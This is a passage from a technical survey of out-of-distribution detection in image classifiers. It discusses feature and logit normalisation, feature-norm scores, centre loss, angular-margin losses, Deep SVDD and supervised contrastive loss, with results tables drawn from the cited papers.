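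The share of images in the correct cluster rose from 84.8% to 95.1% on MNIST and from 73.5% to 91.4% on USPS, both collections of handwritten digits. A rival method with a purpose-built clustering loss reached 89.0% on MNIST and 79.0% on USPS. Batch and layer normalisation, two common ways of standardising activations, reached only about 71% on MNIST. Dividing the codes by their length after ordinary training did not help either, although the evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which the digit 7 remained split into two groups.

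Aytekin and colleagues also tested novelty detection. They chose one digit as the anomaly and removed 90% of its training images, so the digit was rare in training rather than new. They grouped the codes into nine clusters and scored each image by the cosine similarity between its code and the nearest cluster centre. Averaged over the ten choices of digit, AUROC was 79% without normalisation in training and 91% with it.

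Normalisation improved the result for nine of the ten digits, but for the digit 9 AUROC fell from 89% to 75%. The digit 4 improved from 50%, but only to 78%. These two digits are the cases closest to near-OOD detection, and Aytekin and colleagues suggest that they look too similar in some people's handwriting.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, normalised the features of image classifiers during both training and testing. Their networks matched or beat the benchmark after a small fraction of its training time. Normalisation also raised the worst result among networks that started from different random weights, which matters to anyone training only one. The networks reached neural collapse, in which each class's features shrink towards a single point, earlier than usual. Haas and colleagues linked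 this to the improved out-of-distribution detection but did not call it the sole mechanism.

Later papers describe this result in conflicting ways. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) cites it as evidence that normalisation causes early collapse and improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it for nearly the opposite view, that collapse harms detection and normalisation partly undoes the harm. The first description is closer to what Haas and colleagues wrote. But normalisation changes both feature length and the speed of collapse, so an improvement after normalisation could be due to either.

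### Normalising the logits

LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, tackles overconfidence one layer later. Writing f for the vector of logits, its loss is

L = −log [ exp(f_y / (τ‖f‖)) / Σ_k exp(f_k / (τ‖f‖)) ]

Scaling up all the logits no longer reduces this loss, because dividing by their length ‖f‖ cancels the increase. The temperature τ plays the same role as 1/s above and has to be tuned on held-out data.

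Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the training features varied in each direction. With the LogitNorm loss, the features barely varied in several directions, a form of feature collapse. This leaves a distance-based detector fewer directions in which a novel input could stand out.

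They also trained a network with only two feature dimensions, so that they could plot the features without distortion. House numbers, the novel inputs, gathered near the origin. According to Ding and colleagues, this already happens with ordinary cross-entropy, and LogitNorm encourages it. Their argument starts from a bound on the length of the logit vector:

σ_min ‖z‖ − ‖b‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ σ_max ‖z‖ + ‖b‖

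Here σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the classifier's weight matrix, which describe how much it can shrink or stretch a vector, and b is the vector of offsets. The offsets were small in their networks, so ‖f‖ was roughly proportional to ‖z‖. Dividing by ‖f‖ therefore amounts to dividing by the feature's distance from the origin. The lower bound needs a qualification when there are more feature dimensions than classes, because a feature perpendicular to all the weight vectors has no effect on the logits, however long it is.

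Their alternative, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the feature's average distance from the decision boundaries. If k is the predicted class, this distance is

D(z) = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} |(w_k − w_i) · z + b_k − b_i| / ‖w_k − w_i‖

Each term is the distance from z to the flat boundary between class k and class i. When the offsets are zero, doubling z doubles both the logits and D(z), so ELogitNorm, like LogitNorm, removes the incentive to lengthen features. LogitNorm's divisor, in its approximate form, is zero only at the origin, whereas D(z) is zero wherever all the logits are equal, which for 512 feature dimensions and ten classes is a flat subspace with 503 dimensions. Ding and colleagues argue that this difference keeps the features from collapsing towards a single point.

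The table shows AUROC for networks trained with each loss, with softmax confidence as the score. The network is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

| Known set | Novel inputs | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.03% | 92.33% | 92.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73% | 96.74% | 96.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27% | 78.47% | 79.68% |
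| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.76% | 81.53% | 84.51% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34% | 82.66% | 83.06% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13% | 93.04% | 93.58% |
| ImageNet | near | 76.02% | 74.62% | 76.88% |
| ImageNet | far | 85.23% | 91.54% | 93.19% |

Both losses improve far-OOD detection on every known set. For near-OOD inputs, LogitNorm helps only on CIFAR-10 and does slightly worse than cross-entropy on the other three. ELogitNorm makes up most of that shortfall, but its only near-OOD gain outside CIFAR-10 is less than a point. That gain is the average of a rise in AUROC on NINCO, from 79.95% to 83.24%, and a fall on SSB-hard, a set chosen to be difficult, from 72.09% to 70.52%.

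The effect on classification accuracy was small. After 200 epochs (passes through the training data), CIFAR-100 accuracy was 77.47% with cross-entropy, 76.06% with LogitNorm and 77.37% with ELogitNorm.

### Normalising only at test time

Retraining is impractical for large pretrained models, whose training data may not be public. Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, therefore leaves the network unchanged. It divides every training feature by its length, computes the class means and shared covariance from the normalised features, and normalises each test feature before measuring its Mahalanobis distance.

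They compared this with the plain score on the same 44 ImageNet classifiers and five novel datasets as before. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the five sets and separately for NINCO, whose images they consider free of hidden ImageNet classes.

| Network | Five sets, plain | Five sets, normalised | NINCO, plain | NINCO, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
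| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 95.5% | 44.5% | 98.3% | 59.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-L, "augreg" training | 21.0% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 28.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks when results were averaged over the five sets. The exceptions were the ordinary ResNet-50 and two of the augreg transformers, whose feature norms already varied little. Relative Mahalanobis distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%.

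An experiment by Müller and Hein on the SwinV2-B network supports this explanation. They multiplied the features of novel images by a constant, which changed their length but not their direction, and left the features of known images unchanged. The plain detector rejected every novel image when the features were twice their original length, and accepted every one when they were about half their original length or shorter, all the way down to zero.

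A vector of zeros counts as familiar when it lies nearer to a class mean than real members of the class do. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, which has 1,024 dimensions, random deviations alone give an ordinary known input a squared distance of around 1,024 from its class mean. The zero vector has no such deviations, so it is closer if the class means lie near enough to the origin relative to the spread of the data.

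Normalisation also made the classes' variances more similar, as the shared covariance requires. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variances depart from the shared ones, averaging the squared relative difference over all directions. This figure fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 for the augreg ViT-B. The detector's false alarms also spread more evenly across the classes. The 5% of known test images that it rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards.

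The improvement was clearest on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours. A detector failed on a kind if it accepted at least 10% of those images. Using the plain score, it failed on 10 of the 17 kinds with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-based transformer. After normalisation, it failed on none with either network.

Even after features are projected onto the sphere, it still matters to estimate how they vary in different directions. Nearest-neighbour search also uses normalised features but doesn't make this estimate, and its average FPR95 is 48.9%, far above the 34.9% of Mahalanobis++.

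### The feature norm as evidence of novelty

The main objection to normalisation is that it discards the length of the feature vector, which may itself indicate novelty. Two images might have feature vectors that point in the same direction, one with length 20 and the other with length 2. The first may be a clear picture of a dog, and the second an unfamiliar object that weakly activates a few dog filters. Normalisation maps both to the same point on the unit sphere, so a detector that uses only normalised features cannot separate them.

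Park and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported that as a classifier trains, known inputs acquire hidden features with a larger norm, or length, than novel ones, even when weight decay reduces the lengths overall. The plain norm reflects the neurons that an input activates but not those it deactivates, so they proposed a "negative-aware" norm that captures both. Liu and Qin (2025), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, built a detector that combines the feature norm with the feature's alignment to the class weight vectors.

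Cross-entropy plausibly explains this pattern, because training rewards long features for known images and a novel image may lack the parts that produce them. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* gives a similar explanation, but warns that unrecognisable or deliberately manipulated images can also activate a network strongly.

Müller and Hein found that the pattern doesn't hold generally. In many large ImageNet models, natural novel images such as those in NINCO had longer features than the known images, while noise images mostly had shorter ones. A rule that treats short features as novel would reject most of the noise images but miss many of the natural ones. They attribute the earlier finding largely to simple networks trained for a very long time.

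A long feature vector can also be misleading when the input belongs to a known class. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the example of a perfect cat picture that a density model rejects only because the picture's feature norm is unusually high. In the paper's experiments, normalising the features substantially improved detection on far-OOD data.

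Yet the length carries useful information in some networks. On the ordinary ResNet-50 in Müller and Hein's tests, normalisation lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0%. The length therefore seems to have helped this network detect images very different from its training data, but made similar ones harder to detect.

One way to use both kinds of information is to normalise the features in training and measure their original length afterwards. If the loss depends only on ẑ, it no longer rewards long features directly, and the length can vary for other reasons. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, trained on ẑ and used ‖z‖ as the novelty score. They argue that this separation preserves information that standard training loses. The change takes two lines of code.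 After 60 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 came within two AUROC points of several leading methods on some of the novel sets. Regmi and colleagues (2024), in *T2FNorm*, also train on normalised features and compute the score from the unnormalised ones. They caution that adding normalisation alone does not guarantee a substantial improvement.

### Keeping part of the norm

Janiak and colleagues offer a compromise for networks that are already trained. They replace z / ‖z‖ with

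φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

which leaves the direction unchanged and gives the vector a length of ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 keeps the original feature, and β = 1 puts it on the unit sphere. Take two features with lengths 10 and 40, a ratio of 1 to 4. With β = 0.5, the lengths become 3.2 and 6.3, a ratio of 1 to 2, so the longer feature is still longer but by less. With β = −1, the ratio grows to 1 to 16. With β = 2, the order reverses and the longer feature becomes the shorter one. Only these ratios matter to a Mahalanobis detector, because its covariance matrix absorbs any scaling that applies equally to all features.

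The best β differed widely between models and novel datasets, and was sometimes negative. To choose β without novel examples, Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the known data that predict good detection, and settled on two.

The first is local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how many directions the data occupy around a typical point. If features lie along a line, doubling the radius of a small neighbourhood doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet, it quadruples them. With r_j as the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and k = 50, the estimate is

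LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k)]

The other predictor is the within-class spectral slope. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class covariance's eigenvalues, plotted from largest to smallest. A steep line means that a few directions account for most of the variation within classes.

Across models, a lower product of LID and the steepness of the slope went with a lower FPR95. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude. They explain the link by splitting the Mahalanobis score into two factors:

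MD = ‖δ‖² × Σ_i (p_i / λ_i)

Here δ is the deviation from the class mean, λ_i is the variance in direction i, and p_i is the share of ‖δ‖² in that direction. With a steeper slope, the score depends more on the direction of the deviation, and the scores of ordinary known inputs may vary more.

To choose β for a given model, Janiak and colleagues compute the product at steps of 0.25 from β = −2 to β = 2 and take the most pronounced turning point inside that range. This is usually a maximum, which is surprising because a low product predicts good detection across models. They point out that a pattern across models at β = 0 need not determine the best β within one model. The evidence for the selection rule is therefore mainly its performance in tests.

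The table shows average FPR95 for 12 ImageNet transformers on five novel datasets.

| Score | Original features (β = 0) | Unit sphere (β = 1) | Chosen β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

The average gain over full normalisation is under one point, but it is larger for some models. On a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, full normalisation raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen β brought it back to 25.3%. On a CLIP model, full normalisation lowered FPR95 from 33.5% to 27.8%, and the chosen β lowered it further to 26.4%. The method can avoid some of the harm that Mahalanobis++ does to models whose feature norms are already well behaved.

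Most of the remaining errors involve novel inputs that resemble known classes. Even with Mahalanobis distance and the chosen β, the detector accepts more than half of the near-OOD images. Its FPR95 was 57.8% on the near-OOD sets and 20.2% on the far-OOD sets, compared with 59.0% and 20.6% on the unit sphere.

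## Losses that pull each class together

Normalisation fixes the length of a feature vector but doesn't control how widely the features of a class spread around their prototype. Compactness is the tightness of this spread. For a class c with prototype μ_c, one way to measure it is the mean squared distance

V_c = (1/N_c) Σ ‖z_i − μ_c‖²

A smaller V_c means a more compact class. On the unit sphere, the mean angle between the features and their prototype also measures compactness. Rejection depends on the spread relative to the gaps between classes, so neither measure means much alone. For example, if we halve every feature vector, V_c falls to a quarter, but the classes overlap exactly as much as before.

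Cross-entropy is close to zero for any feature far enough on the correct side of the boundaries, so it can leave clusters loose. The losses below either add a term that pulls each feature directly towards the centre of its class, or change the softmax so that a loose cluster has a high loss.

### Centre loss

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced centre loss. A face recognition system has to compare photographs of people who were not in its training data, so it relies on distances between features and not on the classifier's answer. Centre loss gives each class a centre c_k and penalises the squared distance to it:

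L_C = ½ Σ ‖z_i − c_{y_i}‖²

where y_i is the class of input i. The gradient with respect to z_i is z_i − c_{y_i}, so each training step pulls the feature straight towards its centre. The pull is proportional to the distance, which means that a feature ten units away feels ten times the pull of a feature one unit away.

The centres have to follow the features as the encoder changes. Averaging over the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so Wen and colleagues use only the current batch of training inputs. If the batch contains n_j inputs of class j, the update is

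c_j ← c_j + α Σ (z_i − c_j) / (1 + n_j)

with the sum over those inputs. Suppose that features have one dimension, the centre is at 0, and the batch contains features at 3, 4 and 5. With α = 0.5, the centre moves by 0.5 × 12/4 = 1.5. Moving only part of the way limits the damage from mislabelled images.

The full loss is the cross-entropy plus the centre loss L_C, weighted by λ. Without the cross-entropy, the features and centres would all shrink to zero. Adding the centre loss with λ = 0.003 raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28% on LFW, a standard set of face photographs, where the task is to judge whether two photographs show the same person.

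Adding cross-entropy doesn't remove the incentive to shrink the features. If all the features and centres halve in length, centre loss falls to a quarter, and the classifier can restore its logits by doubling its weights. Weight decay penalises the larger weights, but centre loss can still fall without the classes becoming more compact relative to the distances between them. *Contrastive-center loss for deep neural networks* (2017) criticises centre loss for ignoring the separation between classes. It proposes penalising each feature's distance to the correct centre relative to the sum of its distances to the other centres.

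### Fixed anchors

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, prevent the shrinking by fixing the centres before training. They work with the vector of logits, v, which has one coordinate per class. The anchor a_k for class k lies 10 units along the k-th axis, so any two anchors are always 10√2 ≈ 14.1 units apart. With d_k = ‖v − a_k‖, the loss for an input of class y is

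L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ d_y

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with −d_k in place of the logits. It depends only on differences between distances, so it doesn't ensure that inputs lie close to their class's anchor. For example, with two classes, an input exactly on its own anchor might have distances of 0 and 14.1 to the two anchors. Another input of the same class, 50 units further out on the line through both anchors, would have distances of 50 and 64.1. The difference is 14.1 in both cases, so the first term is the same.

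The second term, λ d_y, distinguishes them. Because the distance is not squared, this term pulls a feature towards its anchor with the same strength at every distance, whereas centre loss pulls less strongly as a feature approaches its centre.

After training, Miller and colleagues replace each anchor with the mean logit vector of the correctly classified training inputs of that class. The rejection score for class k is

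γ_k = d_k (1 − q_k), where q_k = exp(−d_k) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

The detector uses an input's smallest γ_k as its score and rejects the input if that score exceeds a threshold. To score low, an input must be close to one centre or much closer to it than to the others, so an input far from every centre can still score low if q_k is nearly 1. In the two-class example, the input at 50 units has q_k ≈ 0.9999993 and a score of about 0.00004. The score therefore relies on training to prevent such cases.

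Miller and colleagues randomly split each dataset into known and novel classes, with 20 known classes for Tiny ImageNet and six each for house numbers and CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC for each of the two loss terms alone, for both together, and for centre loss with the same fixed anchors.

| Dataset | First term only | Second term only | Both terms | Centre loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
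| House numbers | 83.3% | 88.8% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 75.1% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.7% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Adding the direct pull to the first term raised AUROC by 5 to 11 points. Fixing the centres helped less, raising AUROC for centre loss on CIFAR-10 from 76.3% to 78.6%.

Known and novel inputs still overlapped heavily in their distances to the nearest centre. Miller and colleagues measured this overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 for distributions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. On CIFAR-10, the coefficient was 0.946 with cross-entropy and 0.868 with their loss. The method also did less well with only four known classes, scoring 87.7% against 92.8% for a rival that learned to reconstruct its inputs. Miller and colleagues suggest that four classes are too few to teach the network features that keep novel inputs away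 from the known ones.

### Angular margins

On the unit sphere, a loss can make each class compact without an extra term. The normalised softmax in the previous section has logits s cos θ_k, where θ_k is the angle between the feature and the prototype of class k. Angular-margin losses lower the logit of the correct class during training, so the feature must be closer to its prototype to achieve the same loss.

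Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, write three such losses as one formula. They replace the correct class's logit with

s (cos(m₁θ_y + m₂) − m₃)

and leave the other logits unchanged. *SphereFace* (2017) multiplies the angle by m₁, ArcFace adds m₂ to it, and CosFace, a loss that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *CosFace*, subtracts m₃ from the cosine. The unused margins are set to m₁ = 1, m₂ = 0 and m₃ = 0.

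Suppose there are two classes, s = 64, and a feature's cosine to its own prototype is 0.1 higher than its cosine to the other. The plain normalised softmax gives a loss of about 0.002. With a CosFace margin of 0.35, the correct logit is 16 below the other, so the loss is about 16.

The next table shows how far a feature can move from its own prototype toward the other before the correct logit stops being the larger one. The margins are those that worked best for Deng and colleagues, and ArcFace's 0.5 is in radians (28.6°).

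| Loss | Correct logit | Limit, prototypes 90° apart | Limit, prototypes 40° apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised softmax | s cos θ | 45° | 20° |
| SphereFace | s cos(1.35θ) | 38.3° | 17.0° |
| CosFace | s (cos θ − 0.35) | 30.7° | none |
| ArcFace | s cos(θ + 0.5) | 30.7° | 5.7° |

When two prototypes are 40° apart, even a feature exactly on its own prototype falls short of the CosFace margin, because its cosines with the two prototypes are 1 and 0.77, which differ by less than the required 0.35. To meet the margin, the feature must lie at least 11° beyond its prototype, on the side away from the other class. CosFace therefore pushes the features of similar classes away from each other, as well as towards their own prototypes. SphereFace's margin shrinks as the prototypes get closer, so similar classes get the smallest margin, which Wang and colleagues consider a weakness.

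Deng and colleagues also tried adding a simple compactness penalty, the mean angle between each feature and its prototype, to the normalised softmax loss. They measured the resulting angles on the training faces and the accuracy on CFP-FP, a test that compares frontal and profile photographs.

| Loss | Mean angle to own class centre | Mean angle from a class centre to the nearest other one | Accuracy on CFP-FP |
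| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised softmax | 50.5° | 59.2° | 89.79% |
| With compactness penalty | 17.5° | 24.1° | 93.81% |
| ArcFace | 38.5° | 65.8° | 95.56% |

The penalty cut the spread within classes by about two thirds, but the gaps between classes shrank almost as much. ArcFace's clusters were more than twice as wide, but they were farther apart relative to their width, and accuracy was higher.

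These tests use people who were absent from training, so they show that an encoder can separate unseen classes from one another. Novelty detection instead requires unseen classes to lie far from the known ones.

### Deep SVDD and the enclosing ball

In one-class anomaly detection there are no class labels to train on, so the compactness term has to do all the work. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains an encoder to bring all the training features close to a fixed point c:

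L = (1/n) Σ ‖z_i − c‖² + weight decay

The novelty score is the squared distance ‖z − c‖². A second version also learns a radius R and penalises only the features outside it:

L = R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖z_i − c‖² − R²) + weight decay

Here ν limits the share of training inputs outside the radius. Raising R² by a small amount increases the first term by that amount, but reduces the second by 1/(νn) of it for each feature outside. If more than νn features are outside, the total loss decreases, so R grows. With ν = 0.1, the best radius leaves at most 10% of the training inputs outside.

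In Deep SVDD, the boundary that Ruff and colleagues call a hypersphere encloses a ball around c. Known inputs belong inside the ball, and distance from c indicates novelty. This hypersphere is different from the unit sphere of normalised features, where all features, known or novel, lie on the surface and each class occupies a patch of it. Distance from the unit sphere's centre is always 1, so it can't distinguish novel inputs from known ones.

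### The trivial solution

An encoder that outputs the centre c for every input makes every distance to c zero, so its loss, apart from weight decay, is zero, the lowest possible value. But it scores novel and known inputs the same, so its AUROC is 50%. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse.

A standard network can reach this solution easily. Each layer computes σ(Wh + b), where h is the previous layer's output, b is a vector of bias terms and σ is the activation function. If W = 0, the layer outputs σ(b) whatever the input is, and the later layers can turn this constant into c. Ruff and colleagues therefore impose three restrictions:

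- **The centre is fixed, and is not the output of a network with all weights at zero.** If training could move c, it could set all the weights to zero and put c at the resulting output. Ruff and colleagues set c to the encoder's mean output on some training data, computed before Deep SVDD training begins.
- **The layers have no bias terms.** This removes the constant b from the calculation above.
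- **The activation functions have no upper or lower bound other than zero.** A sigmoid unit, for example, never exceeds 1. If one of its inputs is positive for all the training data, a very large weight on that input keeps the unit's output near 1, and the next layer can use it as a bias term. ReLU has no upper bound, so it is allowed.

These restrictions rule out the simplest ways to produce a constant output, but the loss does not reward the encoder for preserving differences between inputs. In their experiments, Ruff and colleagues started from the weights of an autoencoder, which must preserve such differences to reconstruct its inputs.

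Ruff and colleagues treated each class in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Averaged over the ten classes, the simpler version of Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of 94.8% on handwritten digits, against 91.3% for the older kernel version of SVDD, which doesn't train an encoder. On CIFAR-10, both averaged 64.8%, although the kernel method had a small advantage because they tuned it on some labelled test images. With birds as the normal class, Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, close to chance.

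### Regularisers against collapse

In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) tried two additions to the loss to allow bias terms again, since removing them may lead to worse features.

The first places a linear layer on top of the encoder and trains it to predict random yes-or-no labels, drawn afresh for every input at every step. This classification task is meant to force the features to differ, but it disturbs training without penalising collapse on average. Random labels can't be predicted, so the best strategy is to answer 50% every time, for an average loss of log 2, and a collapsed encoder can do that just as well.

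The second addition penalises low variance directly:

max(0, t − average variance of the features in the batch)

A collapsed encoder has zero variance, so it receives the full penalty t. A small fixed t prevented collapse in preliminary tests, but Chong and colleagues found that it could severely hinder feature learning. They instead started at t = 0.1 and divided t by ten every three epochs, so after 15 epochs the penalty for a full collapse was 0.000001.

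They also adjusted the weight of each addition during training to keep its contribution at about half the Deep SVDD loss. That loss approaches zero as the encoder collapses, so the protection from the random labels weakens as collapse gets closer.

The results fit this analysis. At high learning rates, the original Deep SVDD and both new versions collapsed to a single point. At a low learning rate, the additions made little difference to the one-class CIFAR-10 test. AUROC was 67.9% for the original, 67.7% with bias terms restored, 68.6% with random labels and 67.6% with the variance penalty. Random labels helped more when the anomalies were CIFAR-10 images with random strokes drawn over them, raising AUROC from 85.7% to 91.3%. However, the results varied by several points between runs.

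Chong and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images. Using the network's original features, a one-class support vector machine, an older detector, reached 75.3% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 67.9% for Deep SVDD, which trained the network further. On the images with strokes, the support vector machine scored lower than Deep SVDD, at 66.7%. Pulling the features together may have discarded some of what distinguishes one kind of object from another, but the two methods also use different scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compactness.

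### Does compactness alone improve rejection?

A classifier with several classes can reach a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every input, known or novel, exactly onto one of the class centres. Cross-entropy would be high if all inputs were mapped to a single point, but if each training input is mapped to the centre of its own class and the centres are far apart, both cross-entropy and centre loss are close to their minimum. Novel inputs are then also at distance zero from a centre, so the detector rejects nothing. A compactness loss cannot rule this out, because the training data contain no novel inputs.

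A tight boundary around the known data can still contain novel inputs. In *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition*, Perera and Patel (2021) trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional code on images of the digit 1 and fitted an SVDD boundary around the codes. Many images of other digits fell inside. They write that more dimensions should reduce the problem but not remove it, so they use the reconstruction error alongside the code. If every point inside the boundary decodes to something like a 1, a 7 that lands there will have a high reconstruction error.

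Most of the earlier evidence, including the gains that Miller and colleagues reported, favoured compactness. Rahul Ray's *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports evidence against it. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss (weight 0.01). The detector normalises features from an early and a late layer and computes their Mahalanobis distance. A small network then combines this distance with the cosine to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The table shows AUROC for each novel set, with classification accuracy in the last row.

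| Measure | With centre loss | Without centre loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| Random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average AUROC | 93.66% | 94.83% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.40% | 93.11% |

Centre loss improved accuracy slightly and lowered average AUROC by 1.17 points. Each column comes from a single run. Ray repeated only the version with centre loss, and over five runs its average AUROC had a mean of 93.37%, a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best result of 94.48%. The single run without centre loss is 1.7 standard deviations above that mean, which could easily be chance.

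The result is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the five runs with centre loss averaged 89.30% with a standard deviation of 0.39 points. The one run without centre loss scored almost four standard deviations above that average. A single run is still weak evidence, especially when we pick out the most striking of three novel sets.

Another concern is that the small extra network trained on 5,000 images of house numbers, which are also one of the test sets. The test images were different ones, but the detector had seen that kind of novelty. This probably did not create the gap. Ray also trained a version with centre loss that used only noise images at this stage, and its AUROC on house numbers was 92.22%, slightly higher than the 91.63% with them. (The paper's text reports a fall to 89.14%, but that is the version's CIFAR-100 result.)

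With centre loss, the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5 in Ray's measurements. Mahalanobis distance already divides by the spread, so this ratio matters more than the absolute gap. The increase therefore does not fit well with Ray's suggestion that centre loss squeezes the classes together and leaves less room for novel inputs between them. Ray also suggests that very tight clusters make the covariance matrix nearly singular. This is more plausible, because the distance is so sensitive to directions with little variance, but Ray did not test it separately.

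The two sets of results may be compatible. Miller and colleagues' score uses plain distances to the centres, with one threshold for all classes, so loose or uneven clusters harm it directly. Ray's detector measures the clusters' spread and corrects for it, so tighter clusters help it less and may remove information that the extra variation carried. Testing this would require computing both scores on the same networks, over several training runs with and without centre loss.

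## Losses that push classes apart

In Deng and colleagues' face experiments, a penalty that only tightened each class also drew the classes closer together. Other losses therefore push different classes apart as well. Dispersion is how far apart the class prototypes lie. Ming and colleagues measure it on the unit sphere by averaging the cosine over all pairs of prototypes and converting the average to an angle, so a larger angle means more dispersion.

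### How far apart classes can be

Dispersion has a ceiling. If C prototypes all have length 1, the squared length of their sum is

‖Σ_i μ_i‖² = C + Σ_{i≠j} μ_i · μ_j

This can't be negative, and the last sum has C(C − 1) terms, so the average cosine between two prototypes is at least −1/(C − 1). The largest possible dispersion is therefore arccos(−1/(C − 1)).

| Classes | Largest possible dispersion |
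| --- | --- |
| 2 | 180° |
| 3 | 120° |
| 10 | 96.4° |
| 100 | 90.6° |

Prototypes that all meet at this angle form a regular simplex, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four. A simplex of C points needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, note that the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet-18 have more than enough dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With too few dimensions, the best arrangement is usually unknown. The same paper reports that the related problem of spreading electric charges over an ordinary sphere has known solutions only for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 charges.

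The average cosine between class prototypes can also be low when some of them coincide. If two of four prototypes are at the north pole and two are at the south pole, the average is −1/3, the lowest possible for four classes.

### Supervised contrastive loss

Contrastive losses compare inputs with one another. The older triplet loss compares one input, the anchor, with a positive that should lie close to it and a negative that should lie far away. Later methods use many negatives at once and need no class labels. The anchor and positive are two randomly altered copies of the same picture, and everything else in the batch is a negative. Because these methods ignore class, they push pictures of two different dogs apart as strongly as pictures of a dog and a truck.

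Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used the labels to correct this. Their loss, often shortened to SupCon, treats every input of the anchor's class as a positive. For anchor i, with P(i) as the set of its positives, the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over everything else in the batch. The vectors z come from a projection head, a small extra network used during training that maps the encoder's features to a vector of 128 numbers, which is then scaled to length 1. Khosla and colleagues discard the head after training and fit a linear classifier to the encoder's features.

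The loss pushes hardest against the negatives that lie closest. In the gradient for anchor i, a negative n has the weight

exp(z_i · z_n / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i · z_a / τ)

With a temperature of τ = 0.1, a negative 60° from the anchor (cosine 0.5) gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of one at 90° (cosine 0). If the anchor is a dog, a cat that the encoder places nearby therefore affects the loss far more than a truck on the other side of the sphere.

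Moving the average over the positives inside the logarithm lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4% with a ResNet-50. The positives already close to the anchor then dominate the average, so the loss pulls only weakly on the distant ones.

Graf and colleagues proved that SupCon reaches its minimum only when the features of each class meet at a single point and these points form a regular simplex, which spreads the classes as far apart as possible. Cross-entropy is minimised by the same arrangement of features if their length is capped. The proofs assume classes of equal size and an encoder that can place every input anywhere. In principle, then, the two losses differ only in how close training gets to the minimum. In Graf and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, SupCon got closer to the simplex and produced tighter classes.

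On CIFAR-10, the class means of even the SupCon network were far from forming a simplex. Graf and colleagues suspect the cause is the final ReLU, which limits the angle between class means to 90°. This limit matters for ten classes, whose means could otherwise all be 96.4° apart, but hardly at all for a hundred.

### SSD+ and KNN+

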